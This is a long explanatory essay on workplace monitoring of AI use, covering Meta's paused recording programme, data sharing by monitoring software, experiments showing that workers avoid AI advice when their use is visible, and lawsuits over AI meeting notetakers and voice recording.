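A pause button helps only if people know that something private is about to appear. An employee can pause the recording before opening her bank's website, but not before a colleague unexpectedly messages her about his divorce. Opponents said the changes did not go far enough and demanded that Meta scrap the programme.

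The privacy protections failed within weeks. Meta discovered on 18 June that employees across the company could access the recorded data, and its first fix did not work, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. The data included private conversations. Meta had paused the programme by 22 June, when Washenko (2026) reported the pause in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*.

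Even if every manager had kept Meta's promise not to use the data for appraisals, colleagues could still have read one another's messages. In September Business Standard reported that Meta regarded the programme as suspended rather than cancelled, and that taking part would be optional if it resumed. Meta had not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings.

What happens to workers' conversations with Copilot or ChatGPT Enterprise depends on both the employer and the company that supplies the assistant. OpenAI promised in 2024 not to train its models on ChatGPT Enterprise customers' data. That promise covers only OpenAI, so an employer that has exported its workers' conversations could still try to train its own system on them.

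Suppliers can also pass data on. Researchers from Northeastern University, Vanderbilt University and the University of California, Berkeley tested nine monitoring products, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work. These products mostly track things like working hours and activity and are not AI assistants. The researchers signed up as an employer, set up the software, logged in as a worker and captured the data the apps and websites sent out.

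*Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) found that all nine products it examined sent details such as names, email addresses or the employer's name to outside companies. The researchers counted 121 instances, of which 76 involved a manager's account and 45 an ordinary worker's. Recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and AppLovin, an advertising company.

The products also sent information about online activity, such as device details and the pages a person visited, to 145 outside web domains. One product contacted 14 of these domains and another contacted 54. Three products could collect a worker's location while the app was in the background, so the tracking could continue after she had clocked out.

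Some of this sharing is less sinister than it sounds, because a software company may need to send some data to recipients such as Stripe, which processes payments, and Intercom, which runs customer support. The researchers could see the data leave but not what every recipient did with it. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* refers to "hundreds of outside companies". That seems too high, since the activity data went to 145 domains, at least two of them Google's.

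Still, it is hard to see why an advertising company should receive a worker's details because her employer wants to know when she clocked in. She would also have had trouble finding out who received them, since only two of the nine suppliers named the outside companies in their public documents, and both left out some that the researchers detected.

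## How workers behave when their AI use is visible

Workers rely on AI less when someone who affects their prospects can see how much they use it, and their work can get worse as a result. The best evidence is *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), an experiment with paid freelancers. An evaluator saw how often each worker took an AI system's advice but did not see their conversations with it, so the results apply more directly to usage data than to prompt logs.

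### An experiment with freelancers

In July 2025 Almog, an economist at Northwestern University, hired 450 people in the United States through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. The job took about half an hour and paid $10. He told the workers that he would invite 30% of them back to do it again for $20, using ratings from a human resources specialist to help decide whom to invite, so they had a reason to care what the specialist thought of them.

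Each worker sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and truck. After answering, she saw an AI system's answer. If it was different, she could keep her own or switch. Almog told everyone that the AI was right 85% of the time. Workers were right only about 55% of the time before they saw its answer, and none of them did better alone than the AI, so switching was usually the better choice.

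Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups. For one group, the specialist saw only how many pictures each worker got right in the end. For the other two, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. Every worker knew what the specialist would see. Almog told them all that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be if they did the same job again with the same AI, a standard that gave them nothing to gain by refusing good advice.

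The two groups whose AI use was visible behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them.

| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Right before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Right in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

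The drops in switching and final accuracy are statistically significant, but the small difference in first answers is not. Workers whose AI use was visible seem to have spent about two seconds longer on their first answers without getting more of them right.

Workers whose AI use was visible could also have become choosier and refused mainly bad advice. To check, Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches made by workers whose AI use was hidden. Their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points gained by workers whose use was visible. Workers who wanted to look independent while giving up as little of the gain as possible would have kept the answers they were surest of and lost less than this, but most apparently did not do so.

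### What the workers were afraid of

The specialist knew almost nothing about these workers, so they may have feared that heavy AI use would make them look bad at their jobs. To test this, Almog told one of the two visible groups he had assured the specialist that all the candidates had good records on Upwork. He expected this to soften the effect, but it made no clear difference. Switching fell by 4.6 points in the reassured group and by 4.0 points in the other. Workers often explained later that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had used the AI less in order to meet them.

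Almog compares the reassurance to a longer relationship with the same evaluator. The comparison seems generous, because one sentence about a whole pool of strangers is very different from five years of working for the same manager. An agent whose supervisor already knows she is good at her job may worry much less.

The experiment also examined what workers thought others would infer about them from heavy AI use. After the task, each worker chose one of three sentences for the public feedback on her Upwork profile, praising her effort, her skill or her confidence in her own judgement. Almog told workers in the visible groups that the feedback would also report whether they had used the AI more or less than average. In those groups, 25.8% chose confidence, compared with 11.9% of the other workers. Effort was still the most popular choice, picked by 48.7% of workers in the visible groups and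 57.3% of the others.

This test was somewhat leading, because Almog had reminded the visible groups that heavy AI use might worry future employers and that the right sentence could help. The result therefore shows which worry people picked after a reminder, but is little guide to how many would have worried without one. But a later questionnaire, answered by 283 of the workers, gave a similar result. They rated confidence as the least important of the three things to show employers in general, and the most important in work done with AI.

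Almog never published the information about AI use because about 30% of those affected objected. His university's ethics committee was concerned that publishing it could harm workers, so he had asked those affected whether they wanted it included and promised to leave it out for everyone if anybody objected.

The workers also held AI use against others, as they feared others would hold it against them. Almog asked 93 workers he had invited back from the visible groups to score 20 real profiles, which showed each person's accuracy and AI use in the first job. The workers were more likely to be paired later with someone they had scored highly, and they would earn more if that person did well. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, while an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Taking the AI's advice three more times therefore lowered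 a profile's score slightly more than getting one more picture wrong.

A simple version of Almog's model shows how much good advice such a penalty could lead people to refuse. Let *h* be the chance that a worker's own answer is right, *a* the chance that the AI's answer is right, and *k* the penalty for switching, measured in lost accuracy. She gets the best score by switching when

*h* ≤ *a* - *k*

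If there is no penalty and the AI is right 85% of the time, she should switch to its answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. If she expects the specialist to score her as the returning workers scored others, *k* is 0.36, and she should switch only when she is less than 49% sure. She would then keep an answer she was 60% sure of over an AI answer that was 85% likely to be right.

Marking down AI users had some justification. If two people had the same final score, the one who switched less had probably recognised more pictures unaided. However, the AI would also be available in the next job, so this was a poor reason to prefer that person.

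Almog's scoring exercise suggests that evaluators do disapprove of AI use, in which case employers can't reassure workers just by telling them the facts. But the scorers had just taken part in an experiment where an evaluator counted their AI use and Almog warned them that employers might dislike it. Some may have learned the prejudice there. He didn't give the exercise to workers whose AI use had been hidden, so he has no comparison that could rule this out.

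### With no job at stake

People also avoid AI when avoiding it has no career benefit. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog gave the same picture task to 220 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. They received $7, plus $5 if they got one randomly chosen picture right. Everyone had to join a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew the caller would also go over how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with the average.

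In that half, switching fell from 44.0% to 39.5% and accuracy from 80.9% to 78.2%. Forty-two of the 110 people felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 in the other half. Almog estimates that the answers they refused to give up were right only about a quarter of the time:

(4.5 × 0.85 - 2.7) ÷ 4.5 = 0.25

This is rough, because 85% is the AI's accuracy on all the pictures and it may do worse on those where people disagree with it.

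Economists call such worries about how one looks to others "image concerns". This experiment shows that they can affect behaviour without any threat to pay or promotion, but not that they are strong. Lowering the chance of winning $5 by 2.7 percentage points costs a participant about 14 cents on average, and many people would pay that much to avoid an awkward minute with a stranger.

Nearly all of the effect came from participants who were not white, but this may well be a fluke. Almog was exploring the data rather than testing a prediction, and he found no such difference in his larger Upwork experiment. If the pattern held generally, making AI use visible would put some groups at a disadvantage.

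### From a percentage to a conversation

The Upwork specialist saw a percentage, much like the figures on a usage dashboard. Nobody in either experiment typed a question that somebody else might read. A call-centre agent's question about a tariff could embarrass her more than a percentage would. She also has no first answer to fall back on, so if she avoids the assistant she must guess, ask a colleague or keep the customer waiting. She therefore has more reason than Almog's workers did to hide her AI use, but she also loses more by avoiding the assistant.

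The specialist saw every worker's accuracy, even when the worker's AI use was hidden. Almog therefore measured what happens when an employer that already records results starts recording methods too. People in Bernstein's curtain experiment also did better when managers could see only the results.

The effects Almog found were steady across all 50 pictures, but the pictures took only half an hour, and the effects could fade or grow over months in a real job.

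### What people think of colleagues who use AI

Other experiments also find that AI users have some reason to worry. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. People who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and the experiments found that others do see them that way.

In the second experiment described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 1,215 people read about imaginary employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the others, whatever the employee's age, sex or job. In the third, 1,718 people played hiring managers whose pay depended on how well their candidate did. Those who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended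 to prefer candidates who used it daily.

The penalty also depends on the work. It disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. AI users then seemed slightly better suited to the job than others. An agent whose company has bought an AI assistant for answering customers may therefore face no penalty for using it, especially if her supervisor uses it too.

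Studies disagree on whether the penalty for using AI varies by age and sex. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked reviewers to rate engineers on identical code. Reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues found no such pattern by age or sex. The tasks may explain the difference, since Reif's participants read short descriptions of a person while Acar's reviewed code. If Acar and colleagues are right, even an accurate report of everyone's AI use would hurt some people more than others.

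Jessica Reif told Dolan that the raters in her studies were giving first impressions of strangers, and that the penalty might be weaker for a colleague known for hard work. The penalty may also weaken with time because, as *Inspired or entitled?* argues, using AI reveals less about a person as AI becomes standard.

Even when everyone uses an assistant, a worker's requests could still be revealing. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people criticise the use of AI for social tasks much more than for practical ones such as writing code. A worker who asks how to apologise to a colleague might therefore lose more respect than one who asks for help with a spreadsheet. A manager could tell these requests apart by reading the log, but not from a usage count.

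### Hiding AI use

Workers who expect disapproval can avoid AI, as those in Almog's study did, or use it without saying so. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) cites work by Schilke and Reimann suggesting that people who disclose their AI use may lose trust rather than regain it.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, surveyed 180 users of AI chatbots, of whom 112 said they had used one secretly. One woman hid from her boss that she used ChatGPT to help with her emails, in case people thought she was "too dumb to write an email".

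Zhang and colleagues then asked 300 people to imagine using a chatbot for a randomly chosen task. If the task was an ordinary search for information, 40% said they would not mention the chatbot unprompted and 16% would rather hide it even if asked. For five other kinds of task, including work and creative writing, the figures were 72% and 54%. The difference came mainly from what people expected others to think of them, which fits Almog's results. Personality and background made no clear difference. However, these are intentions in imagined situations, and they date from the winter of 2023–24, when chatbots were less familiar.

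Zhang and colleagues studied why people hide that they use AI, so they excluded 37 real cases in which people wanted to hide what they had asked about. One participant, for example, had asked ChatGPT about a health problem and considered his health private. These excluded cases may be the most relevant in the study to prompt logs, because an employer that supplies the assistant already expects people to use it and learns from the log what they asked.

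In a more recent and much larger study, Van Nuenen and colleagues analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work, with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 in creative jobs and 125 scientists. Anthropic's AI model Claude had conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and another language model sorted the transcripts by theme. Two people checked 50 of the transcripts and agreed with at least 83% of the model's judgements about whether a theme was present and how clearly.

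Many interviewees took care that their AI-assisted writing still sounded like them, or that they could defend what it said. They worried much less that using AI might hide how little effort they had made or how unsure they were. Van Nuenen and colleagues found signs of AI hiding uncertainty in 30% of the interviews, and in 93% of those the worker accepted this.

The 93% figure should be read with caution. Workers explicitly described the concealment in only 11% of the interviews with such signs. In the rest, the model inferred it from remarks that could be innocent. For example, a worker who says she turns to AI when she is stuck may not be hiding anything.

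In one account, a medical student used an AI tool to ask things she was "too nervous to ask in real life" and to check her conclusions before presenting them to a senior doctor. If the senior doctor could read those questions, she might stop asking them. But he might also discover what she needed to learn, which he has reason to know because he has patients to protect. Van Nuenen and colleagues point out that a beginner's visible uncertainty normally prompts a senior colleague to teach.

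A software developer hid his AI use for a less sympathetic reason, to keep the time it saved him. Developers at his firm shared their AI tools with one another and hid them from management. He had finished one job in 16 minutes, told nobody and kept the day for himself. His employer could fairly want to know how long such jobs now take, but it could find out by looking at the work rather than his prompts.

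In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied freelancers and their clients. Freelancers most commonly disclosed AI use only if the client asked. Nearly two-thirds of them believed that clients could usually spot it anyway, so they took a client's silence as permission. Clients were much less sure that they could spot it and generally wanted freelancers to tell them without being asked. Some apparent concealment is therefore a misunderstanding, which a clear rule might fix.

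Concealment can also deprive employers of useful knowledge. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 professionals in fields such as law, data science and human resources. These professionals learned much about AI from colleagues, but they took pride in removing every sign of it from their own work and saw this skill as proof of their expertise. The better people were at hiding their AI use, the less their colleagues could learn from them. If an employer read prompt logs to recover this knowledge, workers who want nobody to know how they use AI would have another reason to use it where it isn't logged.

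### Typing first and worrying later

Many workers type prompts without first finding out who can read them, which suggests that people are not always this careful about appearances. For *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. At the time, OpenAI had only just begun selling versions for business teams. Participants answered 11 true-or-false questions about ChatGPT and how it handles data. On average they got 36% right, which is worse than guessing, partly because "unsure" counted as wrong. Ninety per cent mistakenly thought OpenAI's privacy policy guaranteed that their personal information would be made anonymous.

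People with stronger concerns about privacy used ChatGPT slightly less often (r = -0.14) and for slightly fewer purposes (r = -0.16). These links were stronger among people who knew of no rules on AI at work and were not detectable among people whose employers had rules. Workers with rules also used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. This may be because firms that write rules are keener on AI, but clear limits may also reassure people who would otherwise hold back to be safe.

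Nirschl and colleagues asked about OpenAI's use of data, not the employer's, so their survey cannot show how people react to a manager who reads their prompts. It does help explain how workers can be sensitive to an audience and still type freely. Almog told his workers exactly what the specialist would see, but an office worker may not know that her employer keeps a copy of her questions, and a copy she doesn't know about can't make her hold anything back.

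Telling workers honestly about the log could therefore make them ask the assistant fewer questions, unless the employer also gave them less to fear, for example by denying line managers access to the log.

### When employers reward AI use

An employer that rewards staff for using AI could create the opposite distortion. In Almog's model, a reward is a negative penalty. If the evaluator gives credit for switching to the AI's answer, so that *k* is -0.10, a worker gets the best score by switching whenever she is less than 95% sure of her own. She would then give up an answer she was 90% sure of for one that was 85% likely to be right. Following the AI too often lowers her accuracy, just as penalising AI use does.

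Almog did not test this prediction, and the workers in his study could raise their figures only by changing an answer. An agent who padded her count with needless prompts would do little harm to her work, but her employer could no longer use the count to judge whether the assistant was useful, and colleagues who used it sensibly would seem slow to adopt it.

In the study by Hwang and colleagues, 39% of clients wanted freelancers to use AI as much as possible. When freelancers read clients' actual policies and said what they would do, they tended to be more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. Reported AI use may therefore rise after an employer starts to praise it, even if nobody has changed how they work, because people who had kept quiet about using AI start to disclose it.

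Employers can encourage AI use without measuring it. Almog's 2025 paper describes research by Grimon and Mills on child protection workers who used an AI tool to help decide which reported families to investigate. Managers encouraged them to consult it in team meetings and trained them to recognise when they had information the tool lacked. Decisions improved, and Almog suggests that this open approach may have removed some of the stigma of using AI. If he is right, employers can make AI use more acceptable by discussing it openly, without ranking workers by how much they use it.

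### Which older findings carry over

Almog's experiments test Zuboff's idea of anticipatory conformity in the way Burton-Jones found missing. Participants changed what they did because they expected someone to judge it. It is less certain that the rest of the older research applies to visible AI use.

| Older idea or finding | Evidence for AI use | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| People adjust their behaviour before anyone objects | Two randomised experiments by Almog, using a count of accepted advice | That people hold back questions a manager could read |
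| Work can suffer when managers see methods as well as results | Accuracy fell by 2.7 points in both experiments | That this happens in ordinary jobs, and lasts |
| Monitored people are slightly more stressed | More people felt uneasy before a short video call | That months of logging cause stress |
| Workers hide useful methods from managers | Workers' own accounts, from Van Nuenen and colleagues and Xia and colleagues | That logging makes them hide more |
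| Monitoring can lower trust in the employer | None of these studies measured it | That prompt logs lower trust |
| People game a measure that an employer rewards | A prediction from Almog's model | How often workers inflate their AI use |

Visibility lowered accuracy here by discouraging people from using a helpful tool. Keystroke counting doesn't usually have that effect, so the fall in accuracy need not contradict the meta-analyses, in which monitoring had no average effect on performance. The loss should therefore be largest where the AI gives good advice and people can do the job without it, though badly. Workers who can hardly do the job without AI may use it even when others can see.

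None of these studies let managers read some workers' prompts but not others'. Workers may well hold back more when a manager can read their words than when he can see only a percentage, because words reveal more. But words can also show good judgement. If an agent questions the assistant's first answer and catches its mistake, the prompts, unlike a percentage, show the confidence that Almog's workers were afraid of seeming to lack.

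## Assistants that record speech

Workers decide what to type into an assistant, but an assistant that records speech also records people who never chose to use it. The most familiar kind is the meeting assistant, or "notetaker", which transcribes and summarises online meetings. In a July 2026 online survey of 500 employed Americans, reported by the television station KEYT, 167 had been in a meeting with one. Call centres use related software to score calls, and some restaurants are trying assistants that listen through staff headsets.

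### From talk to text

The host of a meeting usually switches the assistant on, and it starts once people join. According to the law firm MoFo, the notice other participants get depends on the product and its settings. Some products let anyone pause the transcription, while others let only the host or the subscriber do so.

Otter can send a visible bot into a meeting. Granola instead records sound from the user's own microphone and speakers, so no bot appears. A lawsuit against Granola alleges that the app notifies other participants only if the user has turned on that feature (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*).

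Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text, and the assistant attaches a name to each remark. It can identify the speaker by the account the voice comes through or by comparing voices. People suing Otter allege that it makes voiceprints, measurements that distinguish one person's voice from another's, and uses them to recognise speakers across meetings. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), they also allege that it takes screenshots. Finally, a language model summarises the transcript, often with a list of tasks, and the system stores everything for people to search.

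Suppose the call-centre agent remarks in a team meeting that she has never really understood the night tariff. Her colleagues would probably forget this by lunchtime, and a person taking minutes would leave it out. With a transcript, her manager can search for "night tariff" a year later and find her name, the date and her exact words. He could also ask a language model to list everyone who has sounded unsure about a tariff. Her remark is now much like a logged prompt, except that she had no chance to review it before it was recorded.

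The record can also help the worker, for example by proving that her manager approved a refund he now questions. In a survey described in Tech.co's *Study*, 69% named saving time as a benefit of these tools, and 29% of employees had skipped a meeting because they believed AI would fill in what they missed.

Some assistants also keep recording after the person who brought them has left. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes meetings in which the assistant then transcribed gossip about colleagues and emailed the transcript to the whole team, although nobody in those meetings had set out to monitor anyone.

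### Mistakes in the record

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour-long meeting contains about 9,000 words. If the software gets 5% of them wrong, the transcript has about 450 errors. Most will be harmless, but omitting "not" from "we should not overcharge customers" reverses its meaning.

The errors may also be more frequent for some speakers than for others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found about 35 errors per 100 words for Black American speakers, compared with 19 for white speakers. Speech recognition has since improved, so those rates are out of date, but an employer would still be wise to check how accurately its system transcribes its own staff's accents.

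Software can transcribe every word correctly and still attribute some of them to the wrong person. If six people share one microphone in a meeting room, one person's complaint may appear under another's name. Summaries generated by a language model can also misrepresent a tentative offer as a commitment. For example, "I could probably look at the refunds by Friday, if the system is back up" may become a task with the agent's name and a deadline. If the system stays down, she will seem to have missed a deadline she never accepted. In the Tech.co survey, 48% mentioned inaccuracy or lost nuance as a drawback.

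A worker who disputes a transcript could check it against the recording, if it still exists. But people are more comfortable with being recorded when the recording is later deleted. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automatic minutes in automotive engineering, asked 41 people whether they would agree to a recording that would be deleted after processing and used for nothing else. The average answer was 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). When asked about objections to recording, 12 mentioned personal or confidential information and four feared misuse. Deletion addresses much of that worry, but it leaves the transcript as the only evidence of what a worker said. A fair compromise might be to keep the recording for a week or two, while people still remember enough to correct the text.

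### Scoring calls

Call-centre "speech analytics" software transcribes recorded or live calls and looks for phrases the agent is supposed to say, such as a greeting or a legal warning. It can also measure silences and interruptions, and some products estimate mood from the pitch, speed and loudness of a voice. The supervisor gets a score for each call or each agent.

Software that can score every call weakens one of Bain and Taylor's objections to describing call centres as an electronic panopticon, which was that supervisors had limited time to listen to calls. But the software can give a high score to a worker who keeps to the script and serves the customer badly.

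An agent may benefit more from help during a call than from a score afterwards. The best-known evidence comes from typed support chats rather than speech. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom had an assistant that suggested replies as they worked. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced gained most. The economists think the tool spread the habits of the best agents. That would help beginners, but it is also very close to what Braverman expected employers to do with workers' knowledge. Spoken suggestions may work less well, since an agent can glance at a screen more easily than listen to two voices at once.

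### Burger King's headset assistant

Burger King's "Patty," a voice in employees' headsets that runs on OpenAI's technology, combines help and monitoring. The company was testing it in 500 American restaurants in February 2026, according to *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026). Staff can ask Patty how to make a menu item or tell it to take something off the digital menu. It also alerts the manager when the drink machine runs low or a customer reports a dirty bathroom.

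NACS's *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers* reports that the system listens from when a customer pulls up to order until the car drives away. The company told NBC News that the system does not listen to all of employees' conversations. While listening, it can pick out words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you". Managers can then ask how their restaurant scores on friendliness, according to HRD's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot*, and the company was also working on ways to capture tone.

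Burger King describes this as coaching. It told Durbin that the purpose was "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts" and that the words were one of many signals. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that, after criticism on social media, a spokesperson went further and said the system was not designed to track or evaluate employees saying particular words. That is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier account, unless the spokesperson meant that the system scores only restaurants, not individual employees.

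Even a score for a whole restaurant can identify a person. The Jerusalem Post reports that the language analysis is meant to show managers how hospitality varies between shifts. If one person works the drive-through window late at night, the score for that shift largely reflects her speech. She can also raise it by saying "please" more often, without being any friendlier. The published accounts describe what Patty does but don't measure its effect on staff, so they don't show whether its help with recipes makes up for being listened to.

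### Who must agree to a recording

American federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant agrees. California and several other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree. These rules predate AI assistants, and the pending lawsuits are largely about whether the company that supplies an assistant counts as an eavesdropper.

The main case began in August 2025, and the court later combined four proposed class actions against Otter. The lead plaintiff, Justin Brewer, never had an Otter account. O'Connell recounts in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that another participant's notetaker recorded him on a call. Otter replied that it merely serves the account holder, much as a tape recorder would. The plaintiffs say a tape recorder does not send conversations to its manufacturer to train new products.

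MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that on 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai go ahead under federal wiretap law, California's privacy law and Illinois's biometric data law. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to revise them. Some invasion-of-privacy claims failed because the plaintiffs had described their calls only as "sensitive", but the claim of a plaintiff who had talked to a medical provider survived.

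Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs may argue that Otter was an eavesdropper because they plausibly alleged that it used conversations for its own purposes. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a case. O'Connell, a consultant to wealth-management firms, therefore overstates the ruling by writing that a court has held that a company like Otter can be a "liable eavesdropper".

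Another California judge had gone further in August 2025, in a case about an AI system that takes pizza orders by telephone. According to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025), she asked whether the supplier was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, rather than treating the supplier as an extension of the restaurant. *Thele v. Google*, a case about Gemini's access to Gmail, Chat and Meet, concerned a different question, whether the plaintiffs had suffered any harm that would let them sue in federal court. Capability was not enough to show that, and the court dismissed the case in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal data that Gemini actually accessed or used, as Wen explains. They have since amended their complaint.

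Warning callers that they will be recorded may not prevent a legal claim. In a suit against SoundHound, a woman who telephoned a Chipotle restaurant says she was told that the call would be recorded, but not that an outside AI company would receive it and use it to improve its own models. Bleicher and Landis expect plaintiffs to keep adjusting their claims as early defences succeed.

Eavesdropping law protects workers less than it may seem to. The suits against Otter and Granola depend heavily on how the suppliers use conversations for their own purposes. If an employer's supplier promises not to do that, the eavesdropping argument becomes weaker, but the agent's manager can still read the transcript. In California the agent would have to consent to the recording of a confidential meeting, but a court might well treat staying after a clear notice as consent, and few people would walk out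 of a meeting with their own manager over a recording.

Because of the lawsuits, corporate lawyers at some workplaces have begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026).

### What a voice reveals

Unlike a typed question, a recording of a worker's voice reveals her accent, her age to some extent, and perhaps whether she has a cold or slept badly. Researchers have trained software to look for signs of depression and Parkinson's disease in recorded speech, with varying success. An employer that keeps the recordings can also analyze them later with newer software.

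The best-known American law on voiceprints is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. It requires a company to give notice, obtain a written release and publish a retention policy before collecting a voiceprint. The plaintiffs suing Otter allege that Otter did none of these things, and Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* describes similar suits against another notetaker company, Fireflies.ai. An ordinary recording is not necessarily a voiceprint. In a case against Meta, the parties still dispute whether the company obtained a woman's recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

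The Illinois law gives employees less choice than customers. It allows a written release to be a condition of employment, so the company can require the agent to sign one if she wants the job, though she would at least learn that the voiceprint exists.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if the worker consents. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban (2025), for example, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track whether its agents are angry. The medical and safety exceptions do not cover general stress monitoring or protecting property from theft. Detecting tiredness in a driver is allowed because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

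The guidelines leave some surprising gaps. They allow a call centre to track customers' emotions, so a company could measure how angry callers are and then compare the results across agents. They also allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results are not shared with the people who decide on appraisal and promotion. Under the guidelines, the ban covers only biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so it would seem not to cover software that looks for irritation in the written transcript of a call. The ban would probably not cover Burger King's word count in Europe either, but it would cover a system that judged from a worker's tone of voice whether she was annoyed.

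### What people leave unsaid

Many people believe that recording makes meetings less frank. Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?* reports that leaders' biggest concern is a loss of candour. In *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings*, Harrison and Macchiarella (2026) expect junior staff and people speaking a second language to hold back most. This is plausible, but Korn Ferry reports only opinions, and Harrison and Macchiarella base the "chilling" effect on unnamed qualitative studies.

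Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann (2023), in *Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools*, interviewed 50 American, Chinese and German employees about software that analyses recorded meetings. The researchers found that such tools might make people feel less safe speaking up, or might make them feel safer, perhaps because bullies would know that they were being recorded too.

The Persistent's *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More* reports that Read AI, a meeting-assistant company, analysed 159,870 meetings that used a notetaker and found that women contributed about 9% more than men. Other studies had found that women normally speak 25% less. But Read AI sells notetakers, and it did not compare these meetings with unrecorded ones at the same companies. Firms that buy the product may already have had more equal meetings. The amount people say also does not show what they decided not to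 say.

The best evidence on that question comes from transcripts of central bankers' meetings, made by people long before AI assistants existed. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help prepare the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes first and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish all the transcripts, with a five-year delay for new meetings.

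*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses a full record of what members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee said before and after they knew that outsiders would read it. Meetings became more scripted and more focused on numbers, with less back-and-forth. Changes in the economy could also have altered the discussions, so the paper compares newer members with experienced ones. Newer members have more of a reputation still to build, so they should react more strongly to being read by outsiders.

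In the first part of the meeting, on the state of the economy, newer members used more figures and covered more topics, which suggests that they had prepared harder. In the second part, on setting interest rates, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. They also gained influence over what their colleagues talked about, so Hansen and colleagues think the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

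The economist Charles Calomiris (2020) argues that members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and he cites their votes as evidence. The committee's Washington-based governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993, a fall from about 5.5 a year to one every five years. Yet dissents by the presidents of the regional reserve banks, whose words were published on the same terms, fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. The transcripts alone can't explain why the governors changed so much more, especially as the votes had been public all along.

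The effect could be smaller in an office meeting, because central bankers were speaking for the historical record, while few people will ever want to read the transcript of a call centre's team meeting. It could also be larger, because the bankers had weeks to prepare and five years before publication, while an agent's manager can search her remarks the same afternoon.

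## Whether logging is a harm in itself

Critics of prompt logs can make a stronger claim than that managers might misuse them. They can argue that keeping a log already harms workers:

1. Logs of what workers ask an AI assistant are a form of monitoring.
2. Monitoring of this kind raises stress, lowers trust and makes people less open.
3. Workers cannot easily avoid it.
4. Therefore logging harms workers, even if nobody reads the log.

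If this argument is right, the electricity company harms its call-centre agents by storing their questions, and promising never to look at them would not remove the harm. But most of the evidence for the second premise comes from other kinds of monitoring. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a log is harmful simply by existing.

### Whether a log is monitoring

An employer could dispute the first premise by using the stricter definition from Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, under which storing a prompt without analysing it is not yet monitoring. That would help a company that only stores prompts, but not one whose software scans every prompt for bank details, because scanning is a kind of analysis.

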